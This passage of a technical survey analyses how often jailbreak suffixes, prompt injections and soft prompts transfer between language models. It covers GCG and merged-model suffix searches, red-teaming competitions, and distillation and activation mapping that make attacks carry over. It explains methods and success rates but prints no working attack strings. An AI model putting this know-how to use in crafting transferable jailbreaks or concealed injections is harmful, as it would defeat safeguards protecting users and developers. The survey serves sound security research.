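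A hijacked task may not involve refusal. Forwarding an e-mail, for example, is harmless when the user asks for it, and the model's mistake is to follow an instruction from the wrong source. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, imitating template markers made injections succeed about five times as often, which suggests that how the model tells sources apart matters more here than whether it recognizes harm. Experiments on the refusal direction do not test how the model tells sources apart.

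To change a model's answer to a wrong label, an attack only has to make that label score higher than the correct one, and the model doesn't generate any text after the label.

Degraded text can be mistaken for a successful attack or a safe response. Adding noise to Qwen's activations cut the success rate of one role-play jailbreak to 30%, but Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that the model had often broken off after a few words instead of refusing. Conversely, phrase matching can count incoherent text as a success, as it did with Soft-GCG on the smallest Gemma 3 model.

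## Which attacks carry over to other models

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how often a GCG suffix developed on an open model also works on a commercial assistant whose weights are secret.

### Suffixes from Vicuna on commercial assistants

Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna together, and a third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model from 2023. They joined the three suffixes end to end to make a fourth string, then tried the strings on five commercial models with 388 new requests.

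| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| The three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
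| Any of the four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

(The running text of the paper gives some other figures, such as 53.6% for GPT-4.)

In the last row, the attacker gets four attempts at each request, and one success is enough. For PaLM 2, Google's model at the time, Zou and colleagues also sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted any success, so a request could get up to 32 attempts.

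Extra strings helped less than one might expect because they tended to succeed on the same requests. At least one of the last three kinds of string in the table, or the second Vicuna suffix, succeeded on 46.9% of requests to GPT-4. The last three kinds alone would have reached 65% if they had worked independently of one another. The joined string did worse on GPT-4 than the shorter ones because GPT-4 more often failed to understand the message and asked what the user meant.

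One of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. Some reworded requests might have succeeded without a suffix, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the suffixes.

Even the single suffixes succeeded far more often on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 than the requests alone. On Claude 2, all four strings together succeeded on only about eight of 388 requests.

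### Tests on open models

Transfer to commercial models is hard to study because a company can block known suffixes or add filters without telling anyone. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer among 13 open models instead. They used the same three sets of source models that had worked for Zou and colleagues, made three suffixes with each set, and averaged the results rather than reporting the best.

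They also subtracted the share of harmful replies that each target gave without a suffix. This matters for weak models. Koala, an early chat model, gave harmful replies to 32% of the AdvBench requests without one, so a useless suffix would have seemed to transfer 32% of the time.

The results depended heavily on how the target had learned to refuse. Six of the 13 models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had been trained for safety with preference optimisation, which rewards a model for replies that people or other models rate as better. Most of the other seven had learned to refuse by imitating example answers, a method Meade and colleagues call alignment by fine-tuning.

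Suffixes from the two Vicuna-only sets transferred to the smaller Guanaco model, and suffixes from two of the three sets had some effect on MPT. OpenChat resisted the suffixes even though it was trained without preference optimisation. The average increase in harmful replies was zero on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma and on one version of Starling.

To test whether Vicuna was a poor source for attacks on models with stronger safety training, Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes on the six preference-trained models themselves, individually and in three pairs. None of these nine sets of models produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes did not even transfer reliably between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

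However, many of these suffixes also failed on the model they were made for. On the larger Llama 2, they raised the share of harmful replies by only four percentage points on average. Of three suffixes optimised on both Llama 2 models at once, two produced no harmful replies from either. A suffix that does not work on its source model has little effect to transfer, so the experiment mainly shows how hard it was to find a good suffix in the 24 hours allowed for each search. Meade and colleagues say they are not claiming that transferable suffixes don't exist.

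Their comparison of training methods is more informative, because some of the models started from the same weights. They trained the base version of Llama 2 on answers written by the Llama 2 chat model. Without an adversarial suffix, the resulting model seemed almost as safe as the chat model, replying harmfully to an average of 0.2% of requests over five benchmarks, compared with 0.0%. But GCG broke it within the first few steps of the search, while the chat model took much longer to attack. Suffixes from other models also transferred well to a Llama 2 model trained on a general instruction set plus 2,000 safety examples. A model can therefore refuse nearly every ordinary harmful request and still be easy to attack with a suffix from another model.

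The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They used a less repetitive set of requests, judged replies with Llama Guard instead of phrase matching, and tested open models that had gone through preference optimisation. In 2023, suffixes developed on Vicuna worked on some other models, but not reliably.

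Schaeffer et al. and Rando et al. failed to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models. Images had seemed a promising alternative because Carlini et al. had used them to break every model they attacked, but an attack can work every time on its source model and still not transfer to others.

### Within and across model families

Newer tests show a sharper divide between models from the same family and models from different companies. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026), Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr used GCG for prompt injection. They placed 15 optimised tokens before and 15 after an instruction hidden in text that an assistant would read, such as an e-mail or document. They optimised these tokens on Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and tried them unchanged on seven other models.

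Hofer and colleagues ran the test in AgentDojo, where a program checks whether the assistant has carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an e-mail, so the results do not depend on a judge's opinion of what counts as harmful. The researchers made some injections for one task and others for 18 combinations of user task and attacker's goal at once.

| Model | Injections made for one task | Injections made for many tasks |
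|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The attacker was somewhat less successful against a Qwen model eight times as large as the original model, and only slightly less successful than that against one nearly 60 times as large. Almost none of the success carried over to other companies' models, though Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception.

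The source figures look high because Hofer and colleagues chose 20 task pairs on which at least some of the injections had worked on Qwen3-4B. Over all 80 pairs in their main experiment, the injections made for one task succeeded 23.0% of the time on that model. Their choice makes sense for a transfer test, since there is little reason to test whether a failed attack transfers, but an attacker who picked tasks at random would succeed less often than the table indicates.

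Some of the transfer to the larger Qwen models may also come from the plain instruction rather than the optimised tokens. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction with no added tokens worked about a quarter of the time in tasks involving the messaging program Slack, and about a fifth of the time in banking tasks.

Transfer across families was sometimes more common among older open models. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,000 GCG prompts from 20 source models on each of five targets before testing a defence. Mistral 7B was the most vulnerable, with a success rate of 36%. With requests from HarmBench and only five source models, the rate was 11.8% on Mistral and 5.3% over all five targets. A GCG transfer rate therefore means little without the source models, the target and the requests.

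### Optimising for transfer

A suffix with a lower loss on the source model does not necessarily work better on other models. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on the Vicuna and Guanaco models and tested it on commercial models at different stages of the search. In the first half of the search, the loss fell steeply and the success rate on the commercial models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and the success rate began to fall, which they read as a sign of overfitting. They had used the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps, and note that stopping earlier would have improved some of their results.

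The injections from Hofer and colleagues fit the same pattern. Injections made for one task succeeded more often on the source model than those made for many tasks, but they kept only 40% of their success rate on Qwen3-32B, while the multi-task injections kept 76%. Requiring an injection to work for many tasks probably keeps the search from relying on details that suit only one model.

Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, made transfer to other models a requirement of the search. They attacked merged models, which people make by averaging or adding the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one model. Merging needs no further training, and sites that host open models now offer many merged models.

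Suppose a particular weight is 2.0 in the original model, 2.3 in a version fine-tuned for programming and 1.9 in one fine-tuned for mathematics. The differences from the original are 0.3 and −0.1. A merged model that adds half of each has a weight of 2.0 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 2.1. In general,

merged weights = original weights + Σₖ αₖ · (difference for version k)

where the coefficients αₖ set how much each version contributes. An attacker may know which original model somebody used but not the versions or the coefficients. Zhe and colleagues therefore search for the suffix s that solves

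min over s of [ max over α of loss(request + s, merged model with coefficients α) ]

The search first improves the suffix on the current merged model by trying random token changes and keeping the ones that work best. It then changes the coefficients to find the merged model that most resists this suffix, and repeats both steps from that model. A suffix that depends on one particular mixture loses its advantage when the mixture changes.

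The researchers fine-tuned six open chat models separately on each of five tasks. For each model, they built the attack on a merger of three of the fine-tuned versions and tested it on a merger of the other two, covering all ten combinations. They used the HarmBench classifier to identify harmful replies, and it found none from any of the merged models without an attack.

| Original model | Search over merged models | GCG | AutoDAN |
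|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.8% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.3% | 11.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.2% | 17.4% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 89.1% | 16.3% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 77.6% | 19.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 74.8% | 23.5% | 26.6% |

The gain over AutoDAN, which uses a similar kind of search, was very large on the Llama models and modest on DeepSeek. GCG and AutoDAN worked only from the original chat model, while the new method could optimise its attacks on merged versions of it. The gap therefore reflects both better source models and the strategy of always attacking the most resistant one. The attack also worked on models merged in other ways, with success rates of 56.6% to 69.3% across six merging methods and several numerical formats.

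The same suffixes did much worse on merged models built from a different original. Zhe and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the original model's pretraining. But their "pretrained" models were chat models that had already learned to refuse, so the targets also shared the original's safety training, which could just as well be the source of the weakness.

Most of these studies transfer attacks to models of similar or greater size. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer from larger models to smaller ones. They used GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to make 30,000 prompts for three models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, then ran the prompts on six models with 125 million to one billion. Success rates varied, but jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts produced clearly different shares of unsafe replies. However,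 a very small model may answer many harmful requests without any attack, so its unsafe replies are weaker evidence that a particular jailbreak has transferred.

### Plain-language attacks in public competitions

Large competitions provide the most evidence on attacks that people write by hand. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Almost 2,000 participants tried about 1.8 million times to get 22 models to break rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as handling medical records or shopping for a customer. They succeeded more than 62,000 times.

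The organisers took the attacks that had succeeded against each model and tried them on the others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses. Models differed greatly in how vulnerable they were to attacks written for other models, with o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B among the most vulnerable.

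Some attacks worked on other models with hardly any change. One template with a blank for the harmful request worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 33% on both Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R.

The organisers also collected 4,700 of the best attacks into a benchmark, about 107 for each scenario, and tested 19 models. With ten attempts per scenario, most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario. These models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. As with Zou and colleagues' four strings, one success was enough to count, so these figures show that at least one attack in a large collection usually transfers, not that most of them do.

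A second competition measured transfer more precisely. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 271,600 attempts against 13 models. Participants had to write an instruction into a web page, file or message that an assistant would read. To succeed, the instruction usually had to make the assistant take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

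Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues then took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran them on all 13 models and two others.

| Model on which the attack had succeeded | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% on every other model |
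| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5, more than 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

These attacks transferred between different companies' models far more easily than the optimised tokens from Qwen3-4B did. Whether an attack transferred depended more on the robustness of the model it had already beaten than on which company had built that model. Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models.

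Hofer and colleagues saw a similar difference in the attacks they generated with TAP. On Qwen3-4B, an injection presented simply as an administrator's order often worked on the first attempt. Such orders mostly failed against GPT-5, and the injections that succeeded fitted in with the user's task.

### How selection affects these figures

A transfer rate depends on which attacks are counted. Suppose an attacker makes 100 suffixes, of which 30 work on the source model, 15 work on the target, and 12 work on both. Zou and colleagues and Meade and colleagues count all 100 suffixes, which gives a transfer rate of 15%. The 2026 competition counts only the suffixes that worked on the source, which gives 40% (12 of 30). Cai and colleagues define a prompt as transferable if it works on both models, which would give 12% (12 of 100).

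Selection can also produce the difference between robust and vulnerable source models. In a hypothetical example, people write 100 strong attacks and 900 weak ones, and run each one on both a vulnerable model and a robust model. Within each group of attacks, success on one model is independent of success on the other.

| Attacks | Work on the vulnerable model | Work on the robust model | Work on both |
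|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strong | 60 (60%) | 5 (5%) | 3 |
| 900 weak | 90 (10%) | 0.9 (0.1%) | 0.09 |
| Total | 150 | 5.9 | 3.09 |

The 3.09 attacks that beat both models make up 52% of the 5.9 that beat the robust model, but only 2% of the 150 that beat the vulnerable one. The percentages differ only because many more attacks succeed against the vulnerable model. Such a gap will appear whenever one model is much easier to attack than the other.

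Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The lopsided pattern alone cannot establish this, but the high success rates are better evidence. In the imaginary example, a random attack beats the vulnerable model 15% of the time, while an attack that beat the robust model does so 52% of the time, so beating the robust model does identify stronger attacks. In the competition, attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least 44% of the time on models where ordinary attempts had succeeded at most 8.5% of the time.

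Several other things could have raised that figure. The Opus 4.5 results come from only 44 attacks. Participants beat that model in just 13 of 37 scenarios, which may have been the easiest to attack on any model. They could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so an attack that beat Opus 4.5 may have started on a weaker model. One participant also contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so the attacks were not all independent.

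Chance also matters, because many attacks that succeed once fail when repeated, even on the same model. An attack with a 10% chance of success on each attempt may work once, but it will fail nine times out of ten when repeated. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the 2026 competition on the same models, those on the Claude and GPT models worked at least 50% of the time. The attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on other models, which may therefore be little or no lower than their success rate when repeated on Opus 4.5 itself.

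The overall rate for each target has a different problem, because it includes attacks chosen for having beaten that target. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks (2.5%) succeeded on Opus 4.5. At least 22 of those were among the 44 chosen for beating Opus 4.5, so the attacks chosen for beating other models succeeded at most 1.7% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gives a cleaner measurement because it was not in the competition, so no attacks were chosen for beating it. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time on that model, compared with 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the total included attacks chosen for beating it.

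The table below sets the main results side by side. A dash means that the source has no single comparable figure.

| Attack | Source | Target | Success on source | Success on target | How success was counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix (Zou and colleagues) | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 98% for a similar suffix made on one Vicuna model | 34.3% | Reasonable attempt to comply; better of two suffixes |
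| GCG suffixes (Zou and colleagues) | Vicuna and Guanaco | GPT-4 | – | 46.9% | Same, but any of four strings could succeed |
| GCG suffix (Meade and colleagues) | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | 4-point increase | No reliable transfer | Llama Guard; increase over no suffix, averaged over three suffixes |
| GCG injection for one task (Hofer and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | 61.3% | 24.7% | Action carried out; only task pairs with some success on the source |
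| GCG injection for one task (Hofer and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 | 61.3% | Below 2% | Same |
| GCG injection for many tasks (Hofer and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | 47.5% | 36.0% | Same |
| Suffix optimised over merged models (Zhe and colleagues) | Merged Llama 2 7B models | Other merged Llama 2 7B models | – | 65.8% | HarmBench classifier; average over ten combinations |
| Handwritten injection (Dziemian and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Every other model tested | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% | Action carried out and usually concealed; 44 attacks that had succeeded on the source |
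| Handwritten injection (Dziemian and colleagues) | Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 50% or more when repeated | 0% | Same, with attacks that had succeeded on Qwen |

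## Why some attacks carry over and others do not

A soft prompt and a GCG suffix can be optimised for the same target, but only the suffix is text that can be given to any model. The numbers in a soft prompt may have a different effect inside another model, even one that behaves the same way. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that this explains why some attacks transfer and others don't. They distinguish data-space attacks, which change the input that all models receive, from representation-space attacks, which change the numbers that one model computes from the input.

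### Two networks with identical answers

Their argument starts with two networks that give the same output for every input. One turns an input x into a list of H numbers φ(x), its representation, and combines them using a list of weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The other holds the same information in different coordinates. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, a table of numbers that mixes the coordinates in a way that can be undone. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel in the output:

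(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

If an attacker changes the input, both outputs change by the same amount, so the attack transfers exactly. If the attacker instead adds δ to the representation, the output of one network changes by w · δ and that of the other by w · Qδ. The harm is equal only if

w · Qδ = w · δ

(Gupta and colleagues treat this as equivalent to wᵀQ = wᵀ, but that stricter condition is needed only if every possible δ is to transfer.)

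For example, suppose w is (3, 4), φ(x) is (2, 1) and Q is a quarter turn. The other network then has the representation (1, −2) and the weights (4, −3), and both networks output 10. If a new input changes φ(x) to (3, 1), the other representation becomes (1, −3), and both outputs rise to 13. If an attacker can add a vector of length 1 to the original network's representation, (0.6, 0.8) raises the output most, by 5. Adding the same vector to the other network's representation leaves its output unchanged, because 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.

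Gupta and colleagues then let Q be a random rotation or reflection. The transfer ratio R is the harm to the other network divided by the harm to the network attacked, and for the best δ it equals the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Its average size is

average |R| ≈ √(2 / (πH))

which is 1.2% for H = 4,096, the width of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. Half the time R is negative, so the attack slightly helps the target resist. The chance that |R| reaches even 10% is less than three in a billion. Gupta and colleagues say that the size of the harm falls exponentially with H, but their formula gives a much slower decline, in which four times as many dimensions halve the average. Only the chance of a large transfer falls exponentially.

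In this argument, input changes transfer perfectly because the networks are assumed to compute the same function. Real models compute different functions, which is why GCG injections optimised on Qwen3-4B could fail almost completely on GPT-5. The argument also puts only a weighted sum after the attacked layer, whereas a change to a real model's embeddings passes through dozens of nonlinear layers. It assumes random rotations too, but training does not choose rotations at random. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation, and fine-tuned copies of one model may hardly be rotated at all. The 1.2% therefore does not predict how often soft prompts will transfer. The argument still proves that a representation attack can fail to transfer between two models that behave identically.

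### Tests on real networks

Gupta and colleagues came closest to these assumptions with ten image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random seed. Each classified about 95% of images correctly. Pixel changes that fooled one network worked nearly as well on the others, but changes to an inner layer mostly failed to transfer, though some made at the earliest layer tested transferred a little. Larger inner changes had a stronger effect on the source network but did not transfer any better.

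They then tested soft prompts on eight language models. A soft prompt must have the same width as the target's embeddings, so they sorted the models into groups with 2,048, 4,096 or 5,120 numbers per embedding. The middle group included a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model. They optimised 80 embeddings on one model, placed them before new harmful requests, and fed the same embeddings to the other models in its group. They repeated the attack five times for each source model. GPT-4.1 mini graded how helpful and harmful the replies were.

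The soft prompts almost always failed on the other models, including those that had worked on their source model. But the attack was unstable, and some runs had little effect even on the source model, which Gupta and colleagues say limits their conclusions. They also compared their results with the GCG transfer that Zou and colleagues had reported from Vicuna to commercial assistants, rather than running GCG on the same eight models. Text suffixes often fail to transfer between model families too, so differences in coordinates may not be the only reason the soft prompts failed.

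Soft prompts can transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved four versions from each run, giving them 13 models including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on another of these models as on the one they were optimized for.

On the same 100 ordinary texts, the cosine similarity between models' activations was above 0.9 for any two of the 13 related models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones. Another measure, CKA, compares how each model arranges the texts relative to one another and ignores rotation. Some of the unrelated pairs scored as high as 0.99 on it. Like the two networks in the proof, those pairs have nearly the same arrangement in different coordinates.

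But the related models also behave similarly, so their shared coordinates may be only part of the reason for the transfer. A stricter test would rotate a single model's representations, adjust its weights so that its answers stay the same, and try the original soft prompts again.

### Text and images in vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues also wanted to explain why image jailbreaks had failed to transfer between vision-language models. They optimised GCG suffixes on two such models at a time, without images, and tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They tended to be higher when the target was built on the same language model as the source, while the image-processing component seemed to make no difference. These were in effect tests of language models, and the suffixes tended to transfer better within a model family, as the Qwen injections did.

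A small network called a projector prepares the image encoder's output for the language model. After this step, every pair of models had dissimilar representations of the same pictures. When Gupta and colleagues skipped the projector and optimised the numbers that enter the language model, the attacks transferred. They conclude that image jailbreaks fail to transfer because each projector is different, and that an image affects the language model more like a change to its activations than like ordinary input.

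This account is plausible, but it does not follow from the proof. A picture is an input, just as a sentence is, so changing its pixels is a data-space attack by the original definition. The label changed to fit failures that researchers had already observed. Image attacks also failed to transfer between models that process pictures and text together from the start, and Gupta and colleagues offer only a conjecture about why.

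### Similar models share weaknesses

If text attacks transfer because models compute similar functions, transfer should depend on how similar two models are. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on 20 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much real help it gave.

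A jailbreak's strength here is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest score. A prompt that scores 0.8 twice and 0 eight times has a strength of 0.16 and a success of 0.8. Nearly a fifth of prompts had replies at both ends of the scale, so a single reply would often have misrepresented them.

Angell and colleagues measured the similarity between models using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then divided the number of neighbour links that both models shared by the number that appeared in either. Suppose they had used three neighbours instead of 100, and the nearest neighbours of a question about penguins were questions about puffins, seals and ostriches in one model, and about puffins, seals and whales in another. The models would share two of the four distinct neighbours, so their similarity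 for that prompt would be 0.5.

They then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Across the 380 combinations of source and target, scores were never low when the two models were highly similar, but they varied widely when the models were dissimilar. The relationship between similarity and score was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, giving 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

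A high AUROC means that an attacker can use a similar model to pick out the prompts most likely to work on the target, even if most prompts fail there. For example, the AUROC is perfect if the target resists 99% of the prompts and the remaining 1% are the strongest on the source.

Similar models often come from the same developer, so shared training data or safety training, rather than similarity itself, might explain why attacks carry over between them. To test this, Angell and colleagues made models more similar by distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate the replies of a "teacher". They used three pairs of models from different families, and trained each student only on the teacher's replies to harmless instructions and the student's own refusals of harmful ones. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, their similarity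 rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. So did GCG suffixes optimised on the distilled students. An attacker could use the same method against a commercial model while sending it only harmless questions.

This experiment shows that distillation improves transfer, but higher similarity may not be the reason. Similarity rose sharply at the start of training and then levelled off, while transfer did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because they measured similarity at only one layer. Training the students on a third model's replies would help show whether imitating the target itself matters.

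### Similar shape, different coordinates

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit representations that models share, while Gupta and colleagues claim that attacks on representations don't transfer. These results are compatible because the two papers measure similarity differently. Rotating a model's activations leaves every prompt's nearest neighbours unchanged, so two models can score 1 on Angell and colleagues' measure and still have a cosine similarity near zero. A text suffix can work on both models because each converts the text into its own coordinates. A soft prompt bypasses that conversion, so one built for the first model may not work on the second.

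This also weakens a warning from Gupta and colleagues that one representation attack might eventually work on every model. They cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models converge on the same internal picture of the world as they grow. Angell and colleagues took their neighbour measure from the paper that proposed this hypothesis, and models could converge completely by that measure even if a soft prompt from one never worked unchanged on another.

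Training on the same data also does not give two models the same weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained, three on each of 25 datasets, with different random seeds. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts, with 20 replies per prompt.

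| What the two models share | Correlation of non-refusal rates across prompts | Prompts that reliably work on one model and also on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same original training run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | 58.7% |

(A prompt worked reliably if the model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten. The correlations allow for the noise from sampling only 20 replies.)

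Changing only the random seed affected which prompts worked much more than also changing the data did. The most successful of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the most successful on another in 67% of cases when both models came from the same training run, but in only 27% when they came from different runs on the same data. Still, strong jailbreaks usually kept most of their effect. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. A text attack can therefore transfer well even if chance in training determines exactly which attack works best. All the models are small and had the same kind of safety training. The automatic judge missed many refusals, but the researchers' own labels on four models showed the same pattern.

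### Translating an attack between models

Representation attacks can transfer if the attacker knows how the two networks' coordinates relate. In the two-number example, the attacker would add Q⁻¹δ = (0.8, −0.6) to the other network's representation. This raises that network's output by 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5, the same increase as in the original network.

Nobody knows Q for real models, but researchers can estimate a similar map by running the same texts through both. *PRISM* (2026) fits a linear map on harmless inputs so that

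target activation ≈ W · (source activation) + b

and uses it to carry changes from a smaller model to a larger one. The idea is not new: *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) trained networks to convert soft prompts for one model into soft prompts for another.

Such maps work for harmless changes to a model's behaviour. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took a direction that makes a small Gemma 2 model answer in another language and used it to make a larger one do the same. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved directions from Llama 3 models with one and three billion parameters to one with eight billion, where they usually had similar effects.

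A map between two models can also carry an attack from one to the other. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* mapped the refusal direction both ways between three pairs of models with different architectures. Deleting the mapped direction raised the success of attacks much as deleting the target's own direction did. When the direction was mapped from Mamba, which does not use attention, to Mistral, the success rate was 60.0%, compared with 27.0% for a random orthogonal direction. Both models evidently contained the information needed for the attack in a form that a map could translate.

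Soft prompts sometimes keep part of their effect in another model without a map between the two. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers trained soft prompts to help Qwen3-VL-8B find objects in pictures, then loaded them unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The transferred prompts outperformed written descriptions of the same prompts on 18 of 20 datasets, although most of their value was specific to the original model. Both models come from the same developer, so this is not strong evidence against the transfer failures between unrelated models.

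Learned maps are of little use against a hosted assistant because the attacker cannot read or change its activations. An attacker who could do both would have little need for a map, since they could compute the refusal direction or optimise a soft prompt directly on the target.

### What a transferable suffix does inside the model

The similarity of two models says little about why one suffix transfers and another doesn't. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues made 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. This gave 990,000 attempts per model. They related success to three quantities, all based on the refusal direction:

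- Refusal connectivity is how far the activation for the request alone points along the refusal direction.
- Suffix push is how much the suffix reduces that amount.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction.

In the earlier example, the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the activation was (2, 6). Their dot product, 6, is the refusal connectivity. If a suffix changes the activation to (1, 2), the dot product falls to 2.2, so the suffix push is 3.8. The rest of the movement is (1.28, −0.96), and its length, 1.6, is the orthogonal shift.

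The table gives the coefficients of a logistic regression on all three quantities together. Increasing a quantity by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by eᶜ, where c is its coefficient, when the other quantities are at their averages.

| Quantity | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
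| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

On Qwen, increasing push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 21, which would raise a 1% chance to about 18%. Push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own refusal connectivity was a stronger predictor. Orthogonal shift had a positive coefficient on all four models when considered alone, but its coefficient was negative on Vicuna and Llama 2 when the regression included the other quantities.

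A suffix made for one request had only a weak tendency to work better on requests with a similar meaning. Similarity of meaning by itself explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, while the three quantities and their interactions explained 19% on Llama 3.2 and 50% to 69% on the other models.

Ball and colleagues measured a suffix's push, or how strongly it suppresses the signal for refusal, on the target model with the suffix in place, just before the reply. This measurement is close to the outcome it is meant to predict, so the finding is partly that suffixes which suppress the refusal signal produce fewer refusals. Measuring the push also requires the target's activations, so an attacker could not use it to choose suffixes for a hosted assistant.

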